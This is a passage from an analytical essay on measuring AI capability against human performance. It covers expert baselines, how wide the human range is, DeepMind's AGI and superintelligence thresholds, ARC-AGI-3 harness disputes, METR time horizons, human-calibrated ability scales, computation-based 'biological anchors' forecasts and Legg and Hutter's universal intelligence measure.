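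GPQA illustrates the second fault. The 65% expert score comes from the full set of 448 questions, while a model's score usually comes from the 198 questions in the Diamond subset, so comparing the two mixes differences in ability with differences in the questions.

The missing uncertainty is often large enough to matter. If a panel scores 70% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198), or about 3.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 64% to 76%. The o1 score of 77.3% is only just outside this range and has a similar margin of error. The calculation covers only luck with the questions. Using a different panel of PhD holders would add more variation, which nobody can estimate from a single average.

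Better reporting would fix some of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited and what resources they had. A harder problem is that performance can differ from competence, a distinction that *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) takes from the psychologist Chaz Firestone. A rushed volunteer may fail a question she could answer on another day. A badly worded prompt can likewise make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer. Romero and colleagues would go further by replacing such baselines with scales normed on the world population, but they agree that humans are a sensible reference.

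### How wide the human range is

If AI goes from matching the weakest people to matching the strongest within weeks, a forecaster can ignore which humans to use as the benchmark. The width of the human range also matters because it helps determine how long people will have between AI that matters economically and AI that could threaten their existence, according to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

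Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that the range of human intelligence is tiny. In *My Childhood Role Model* he drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and the last two almost touching. He reasoned that the two men's brains have the same parts and differ by minor "engine tweaks" at most. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Bostrom used a similar picture in his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, quoted by Haas (2015), to forecast that AI would need many years of hard work to reach the village idiot, and "a few moments later" would be beyond the physicist Ed Witten.

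Chess programs took much longer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program to play at beginner level, a rating of about 800, to 1957. The first program rated above every human was Rybka, which reached 2902 in 2006, 49 years later. If ratings had risen at a constant rate, programs would have passed the average player, rated about 1500, in the early 1970s, more than thirty years before they passed the champion.

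Other games took decades as well. Go programs needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), and Grace put the figure for English draughts at about 38 years. In the video game StarCraft, programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Progress was much faster in image recognition, where programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one, though they had taken over 14 years to reach the untrained level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

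How sudden AI progress looks depends heavily on the human level from which it is measured. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that in six months, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. That progress looks sudden when counted from the first professional they beat, but it came at the end of a long period of improvement when counted from beginner level.

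Part of this dispute is over what "distance" means. Yudkowsky's argument was about brain designs, whereas AI Impacts counted years of engineering, and a small difference in design can take many years to engineer. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives the example of runners, whose bodies have nearly identical designs even though the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as a mediocre runner. Removing a random part from a machine will often make it worse, but an engineer can't necessarily improve it easily by adding one. So the similarity of human brains is only weak evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly. The record counts mainly against Bostrom's version, which was explicitly about time, and Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long the crossing would take.

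AI Impacts cautioned that most of its examples are board games and that AI that speeds up its own development might behave differently. Language models do seem to cross the human range faster. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors, and o1, which OpenAI announced four months later, did better than 89%. Margondai and colleagues find that where models have passed experts, they have usually taken one or two years to get there from well below expert level.

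That last figure excludes tests on which the crossing has not happened, so it is probably too low for cognitive work in general. Still, the figures for science questions and chess are very far apart. A forecaster who says only "human" might leave the date uncertain by a year for one ability and by decades for another.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of these tasks, because current models already are.

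Genewein and colleagues set a far higher threshold for superintelligence. In virtually all domains of human activity, the system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps ten times or more. With 20,000 experts, that means improving on 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less. A system that only matched experts in every domain would fall between the two thresholds. Genewein and colleagues don't define either threshold sharply because they think of intelligence as a continuum, along the lines of Legg and Hutter's measure.

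The definition uses a past date, 2010, because better tools, textbooks and education keep making people more capable, which raises the standard a machine has to beat. At the extreme, people could match any superintelligence by building one themselves and giving it the task. The experts in the definition can't do this, because ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

Chess has a mild version of the same problem. The highest human rating rose from Garry Kasparov's 2851 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, and AI Impacts thinks the record would probably be lower if top players had not been able to learn from chess programs. The rise was too small to matter here, since Rybka's rating of 2902 was above both.

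Genewein and colleagues also consider letting the humans keep their newest tools. A system would then be superintelligent when it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and decide against it because it sets a higher bar, potentially much higher, and could make readers forget that people would still have to use the system to get results they find worthwhile.

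Their definition of AGI lacks the same protection, because it refers to the median performance of "today's humans" without specifying which tools they may use. In a national survey cited by Margondai and colleagues, 39.4% of American adults aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. If the median adult may use a chatbot, every better chatbot raises the level the next one has to reach. A forecaster could easily correct this by specifying an unaided adult, or one with the tools of a stated year.

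The threshold for superintelligence has a different weakness. It can't be tested directly, because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010. Problems that a research community has failed to solve for a decade are a partial substitute, because they show what that community could not do. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that AI had settled one such problem, a long-open question about quantum computers. But one success is little evidence about performance in virtually all domains. The definition is clear enough to recognise a system far above the threshold, but less useful for dating when a system crosses it.

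### Individuals and collectives

Some critics think it is a mistake to compare AI with individual humans. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) distinguish two assumptions behind such comparisons. The first is that intelligence belongs to individuals, although firms, academic communities and whole countries also solve problems. The second is that testers should examine each individual alone, although much intelligent behaviour happens among other people. They note that Bostrom rejected the first and compared machines with the combined intellect of humanity, which they think would be difficult or even impossible to measure.

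In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger, both at the University of Western Australia, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, they say, language took thousands of years of joint effort, and groups can outperform their best members. They call the usual comparison with AI a "category error" and the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence "more hype than insight".

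The objection is right that a machine can beat every individual without beating humanity. Frey used wheels with flat spots to make a similar point. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence largely answers this part of the objection, because it compares the machine with a very large, well-coordinated group that has all the accumulated culture of 2010. For the human side, it takes whichever does best, the strongest individual or a group of the ideal size. Real organisations are rarely so well run, so the definition is generous to humans.

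Part of the objection stands, because the AGI threshold still refers to one median person and neither threshold requires a body or a social life. But calling the comparison a "category error" is too strong. If a group of people and a machine both produce a proof or a diagnosis, we can compare the results, just as Watt could compare the water raised by a horse and by an engine, however differently they worked. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also describe AI systems as processing information in isolation, which doesn't describe the teams of AI agents that developers already run well. Genewein and colleagues expect that a superintelligence might be a collective of millions of copies. And a language model learns from text that millions of people wrote, so comparing one model with one person isn't quite comparing two individuals.

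### ARC-AGI-3

The organisation ARC Prize designs tests that are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The human level on these tests can mean the score of a group or the success rate of individual attempts. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from 2025, people collectively solved essentially every task, but only 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded, according to Margondai and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model from November 2026, scored 95.8%, well above the success rate of individual attempts but a little below the group's score of about 100%.

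ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the player in an unfamiliar game-like environment and counts the actions needed to complete each level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing it, takes its baseline from the upper median of the people tested. A player's score for a level is the square of the baseline number of actions divided by the player's own number. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If the designers had picked a slower person who took 20 actions, the same run would have scored 4%.

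At launch, humans could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. Because of the squaring, a machine could complete every level and still score only 1% if it took ten times as many actions as the baseline on each. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the adapted software, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The human lead lasted about six months if results with the adapted software count, and otherwise remained in November.

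The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, and the adapted one also preserves its reasoning. The dispute had begun in August, when the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI replied that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize wanted to use one setup for all models so that it could compare them fairly.

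A common setup is better for ranking models against each other, but the adapted one seems a fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made each move. On that comparison, the best models have caught up with the median tester on this test. According to The Next Web, OpenAI went much further and declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9%, but one kind of puzzle is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

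### Replacing a beaten test

Whenever models master a test, somebody publishes a harder one. Test designers usually do this because the old test has become too easy to measure the best models, though AI enthusiasts complain that sceptics are moving the goalposts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, explains that models were scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks, which could no longer show much about the best of them.

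Moving the goalposts means changing a standard one has already set. Someone who said in 2023 that a machine would reach human level when it beat experts on GPQA, and who now asks for something else, has done this. The change can still be a correction if the person explains what GPQA failed to measure, but it should count as a forecast that came true and a definition that turned out to be bad. ARC Prize did not promise that passing ARC-AGI-3 would show AGI. It presented the test as a way to identify what AI still lacks, so failing it is evidence against AGI even though passing it would not prove AGI.

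If designers keep only the tasks that people find easy and models find hard, models will do badly on every new test, however capable they have become. A low score at launch is therefore very weak evidence of how far AI is from human level in general. It is more informative to know how long the test stays hard for models, and how hard the designers had to look for tasks that still separate people from machines. If designers ever stop finding such tasks, it will hardly matter whether the human level is set by the median adult or a slightly better one.

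## Units built from human performance and the human brain

Test designers replace a test once models beat it. A good unit for AI would remain usable as models improve, as horsepower did when engines improved. Premise 4 implies that no such unit exists, because measures that work for humans do not carry over to machines. The strongest challenges to this premise are measures that researchers designed to cover both, based on how long people take to do a task, how many people can do it at all, or how much computing a brain does.

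*Unbridled mental power*, Hernández-Orallo's one-page note in *Nature Physics*, is about how to quantify cognitive power as engineers once quantified other kinds of power in horses. Two of its four references are to Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who pioneered the mathematics of shortest programs that the C-test uses to define difficulty. In a 2026 paper, Romero, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the horsepower comparison to explain how different abilities could be measured on a common scale. A count of the numbers someone can remember and a grade for how well she monitors her own thinking have no common unit until somebody maps both onto the same reference points. Watt's unit similarly lets us compare the power that a mill and a light bulb need. On this view, AI lacks such a conversion rule, and human performance might supply one.

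### Measuring tasks in hours

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit group in Berkeley, uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as its unit. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test had questions easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, which could barely get through a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, which could write complex programs in one go. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and used human time to put them all on one scale. The shortest tasks are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems on which experts can spend eight hours.

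An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures this. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Finally, it fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

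The curve is simple enough to write down. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is 1 and the chance is one half, whatever *b* is. Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 1. The agent completes a half-hour task 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% of the time and an eight-hour task 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of the time. Its horizon is therefore two hours at 50% success but half an hour at 80%. A flatter curve would widen the gap.

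A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it does not have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR wants long tasks to be like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

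### The trend since 2019

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives examples. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 managed 4 minutes in 2023, o1 40 minutes in 2024, and GPT-5 three hours in August 2025. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

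Growth has probably become faster, but it is hard to say by how much. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with the enlarged set, compared with 165 days with the old one. Counting only from 2024, it was 89 days with the enlarged set. Some of the difference comes from the tasks rather than the models. The change lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but still considers the enlarged set an improvement.

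The top of the scale is the least reliable part. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. There is also little data on how long people take at that level. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the human time for the other 26. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

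METR's newest update appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on tasks that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that are more open-ended and would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America gives the pace as a doubling every four months, which fits the 131 days that METR found in January.

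Even people who know the measure well have trouble predicting it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her forecast from that January, when the record was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, for the reasons above, but a jump that large in under three months was hard to explain as noise alone.

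### What an hour is worth on this scale

The time horizon is measured in hours, which form the kind of ratio scale the HIU lacked. A 12-hour task is three times as long as a four-hour task, but an AI with a 12-hour horizon may not be three times as able as one with a four-hour horizon. Each doubling of the horizon is also not necessarily an equal step in ability.

METR's logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the line bend. The fitted line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a steady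 rate would move quickly through the flat stretch and then seem to slow down, even though its rate of improvement had not changed.

The time horizons themselves are also less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest gave up or failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

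A usable unit should not depend much on the reference chosen. Watt's choice of horse did not matter, and METR could have hired slower programmers without much affecting the trend. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling. But the doubling time itself would be wrong if METR happened to give the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

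A deeper objection is that human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty for a machine. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique from May 2025, praises the care taken over METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed. One of the tasks, writing a program to match payments across currencies and time zones, takes experts 23 hours 37 minutes on average. The critique questions whether such a figure shows how hard a task is for a language model, and points out that models struggled to circle the letter "r" in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds.

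The objection is right about individual tasks but weaker about averages, because an AI's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer, and a logistic curve describes the fall fairly well. Romero and colleagues cite similar results for addition and anagrams, where people and models both do worse as a simple measure of difficulty goes up. If premise 4 were true, we would expect no such relation, or at best an accidental one. Within software, a measure that works for humans also works for machines, though imperfectly.

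### Clean tasks and messy work

METR does not present the horizon as a measure of intelligence. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The people it timed were also new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

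The tasks are also less messy than most work, since each is self-contained and a program can check the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real tasks: the benchmark tasks involve no other people, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. He also considers the group of people who were timed far too small and biased towards METR's peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

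Some evidence from real work has been available since autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

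The November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. It puts the 80%-reliability horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks. METR-style horizons for the latest models, estimated by extrapolating from their general benchmark scores, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

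The gap is real, but the ratio of 33 compares a figure from actual work with an extrapolation. The essay also gives METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The 80% standard also matters, because agents at OpenAI finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

The effect of messy work on the trend is less clear. According to the essay, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply, but the 50% horizon seems to have kept pace. On the simple curve above, with *b* set to 1, the horizon is proportional to the odds of success at any fixed length. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds nearly tripled in seven months, from 23:77 to 46:54, and for the longer tasks they rose by a factor of about 3.6. This implies that the horizon doubled every four or five months, close to METR's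 own figure. The calculation is rough, because a different steepness would change the result, but it suggests that Witkin's conclusion is too strong and that messy work may not slow the horizon's growth much, even though it lowers the horizon a lot.

Some kinds of work have no horizon yet. Newsroom America reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of programs that a computer checks, but they can't easily do the same for a choice of research direction that takes a year to prove right or wrong.

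The scale also has no point that corresponds to one human. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes the people who finish it, so an ordinary programmer has no obvious horizon of her own, and an AI's 12-hour horizon can't be converted into a number of people. Anyone who wants to date "human level" in these units has to choose a task length, such as a month of work, and justify that choice.

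### Scales for the whole of humanity

Romero and colleagues think METR's use of human time allows a more meaningful comparison than most measures do, but covers too little. They want a measure for every ability, with all of humanity as the reference instead of a few hundred programmers.

They start from ADeLe, a set of 18 scales that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. Eleven scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover kinds of knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared before in books or online, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. METR's measure thus corresponds to volume, one of the 18 scales. Each scale has a rubric that describes what a question demands at each level,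 from 0 to 5 or more. A language model uses the rubrics to grade each question on all 18 scales.

The levels are meant to reflect how rare success is. If *p* is the share of humanity who would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is

*L* = −log_B(*p*),

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, each level is ten times as rare as the one below. A question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3, because 10³ is 1,000. With a base of 4 the same question is at about level 5, because 4⁵ is 1,024. If one ability really has a base of 10 and another a base of 4, a machine at level 3 on both has matched one person in 1,000 on the first and only one in 64 on the second. A profile of raw levels would hide this, so each scale needs its own base.

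To find the bases, Romero and colleagues collected questions with known human results from five sources. PISA and TIMSS are international school assessments, ICAR is a free alternative to commercial intelligence tests, and UK Biobank is a large British health study whose participants answered 13 reasoning questions in two minutes. The fifth, ReliabilityBench, has 401 questions that 189 American and British residents answered. None of these groups is representative of the world's population, so the team asked language models to convert each result into an estimated worldwide success rate. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds correctly answered a PISA question about working out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model had to estimate what share of the world's population would get it right in 2025, allowing for factors such as schooling, forgetting, age and health.

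The resulting bases differ widely. The table applies the formula to some of them and includes the original assumption of 10 for comparison.

| Scale | Base | Level of a question that 1 person in 1,000 can answer | Share of people who succeed at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Volume | 32 | 2 | 1 in 33 million |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 4.2 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 15 | 1 in 10 |
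| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 30 | 1 in 3 |

If these figures are even roughly right, "level 5" on the original scales can mean something only a few hundred living people can do or something a third of humanity can do. Romero and colleagues report that, after they made the scales comparable, current AI is further ahead in knowledge, relative to humans, than in other abilities. This is plausible and fits the uneven profiles described earlier. But they give the finding one sentence and publish no AI scores by ability to support it, so readers can't tell from the paper how large the difference is.

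The bases are also unreliable. Each comes from the slope of a line the team fitted through the average difficulty at each level, and the formula works only if the line starts near zero. For spatial reasoning it starts at almost 2 on a scale of powers of ten, so even the easiest spatial questions in the sample came out as hard for most people. The "1 in 3" in the table is therefore probably much too high. For modelling other minds the slope was negative, which would mean that questions get easier as the level rises. The team attributes this to a shortage of examples.

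The method also uses a language model to estimate the success rate of the whole world population. Nobody knows the true rate, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on samples whose rates they knew. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the rate for the full sample. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, about half the error from using the subgroup's own rate. On PISA it was 9 to 11 points, and on TIMSS 12 to 16.

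On TIMSS, the models' estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.53 to 0.71, while the subgroups' raw rates already correlated at 0.83, so it would have been better to use the raw rates. The correlation for the models' estimates was about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take some comfort from this, because it shows that the method fails predictably, where a culture is far from the model's training data. But most people live in such places, and a scale for the whole world has to work for them.

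Errors in *p* distort the level most for hard questions. If a model estimates a success rate of 54% when the true rate is 50%, the level changes only from 0.30 to 0.27 in base 10. If it estimates 5% when the true rate is 1%, the same error of four percentage points changes the level from 2 to 1.3. A language model also assigns the levels from the rubrics, so the calibration partly compares language models' estimates with each other. More human data would help with these problems.

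It would not fix two other limits. First, human performance can calibrate the scale only up to the hardest questions that someone can answer. With a base of 10, a question that only one person on Earth could answer is just below level 10, and above that there is no one to count. A forecaster of superintelligence would have to extend the rubrics beyond anyone's ability and assume that the spacing still holds. Second, levels based on difficulty for humans may not be in the right order for a machine. Reading the analogue clocks mentioned earlier would be at about level 0.05, since nine people in ten can do it, but it was much harder than that for AI. Romero and colleagues used only text questions, where such reversals are probably rarer.

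In principle, their framework still weakens premise 4 more than the time horizon does. It uses humans as a reference to fix the scale, as a metre bar fixes length, and then places machines and groups of people on it separately. The reference group doesn't have to be typical. It includes babies and people with dementia, so an AI can beat the average of humanity more easily than it can beat healthy, educated adults, but a forecaster can place those adults on the same scale and use their level instead. However, the framework gives 18 numbers rather than one.

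### Computation as the common unit

Computation is an older idea for a unit, and it would give a single number. Engineers count a computer's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A brain doesn't do arithmetic in this sense, so researchers ask how many operations a second a computer would need to do what a brain does. That makes the figure more useful than Frey's count of neural signals, and it is on a true ratio scale.

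Published estimates of the brain's computing power, collected by AI Impacts, range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second, mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. In their 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the requirement at about 10¹⁸ if a simulation needs only the firing of neurons, and about 10²² if it must also follow the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked only what it would take to match the brain's performance on tasks. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

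Cotra turned such figures into dates the same year, in a draft report for Open Philanthropy usually known as "biological anchors". She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount and how much computation a developer could afford each year. The forecast date is when a developer could first afford enough computation to train the system.

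Cotra used biology to estimate the computation required. The simplest anchor is a human lifetime of learning. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 10²⁴ operations in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The most demanding anchor is the computation performed by our ancestors' nervous systems over all of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra put most of her weight between the two, on artificial neural networks that run at roughly the brain's rate and learn as inefficiently as such networks did in 2020. Combining the anchors gave her a median date of about 2050.

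Even huge uncertainty about the brain changes the forecast date relatively little, because the supply of computation grows exponentially. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold a year. If the brain's rate is 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹³, the lifetime anchor rises from 10²² to 10²⁶, and developers need another 6.6 years to reach it. Using evolution instead of a lifetime as the anchor raises the requirement by a factor of 10¹⁷, which adds 28 years. So the hardest question for the forecast was which biological process training resembles, and more precise measurements of the brain can't settle that.

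Developers passed the report's bare lifetime figure of 10²⁴ by about 2022, but the economy was not transformed. This counts against the idea that a machine with a human's worth of computation has a human's worth of ability, though hardly against Cotra, who had given that anchor little weight. Her original median of 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022, now looks late. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her view that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing one reading of the evidence, not giving a new median.

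Much of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years. Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, the halving took about eight months. From 2020 to 2026, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement about fivefold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 500-fold. Computation is an input, like coal. Watt's engines burned much less coal than the older Newcomen engines for the same work, so rating engines by the coal they burned would have ranked the worse machine higher, and a forecaster who dated the machine age by coal supplies would have expected it too late.

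Mother Jones names a November METR report as the most influential evidence behind the recent alarm. The report found that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. METR judged that pace by scores on well-specified tests, without estimating what a brain can do.

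## Scores that combine many abilities into one number

An estimate of the pace of AI progress based on many tests depends on the weight given to each test. In the three-test example, the choice of weights alone could decide whether a machine beat a human. Several groups of researchers accept that intelligence has many parts but still combine them into one score. Judging each of their measures requires knowing who chose the weights, what kind of scale the measure produces, and where a person would fall on it.

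### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious measure leaves the weights to mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then gave each part of that phrase a mathematical meaning. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing keys. An environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and a reward, such as a game of chess or a slot machine. The agent's universal intelligence is

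Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

In Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they could not all be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter chose this rule because it favours agents that use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an IQ tester would mark that answer wrong.

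A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. (Real descriptions would be much longer.)

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find which of two buttons pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1 |

The generalist's total is 0.1 + 0.019 + 0.0001, or about 0.119. The chess program, which plays perfectly, scores 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations. Agents that remember more or plan further ahead rank higher still, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, ranks highest.

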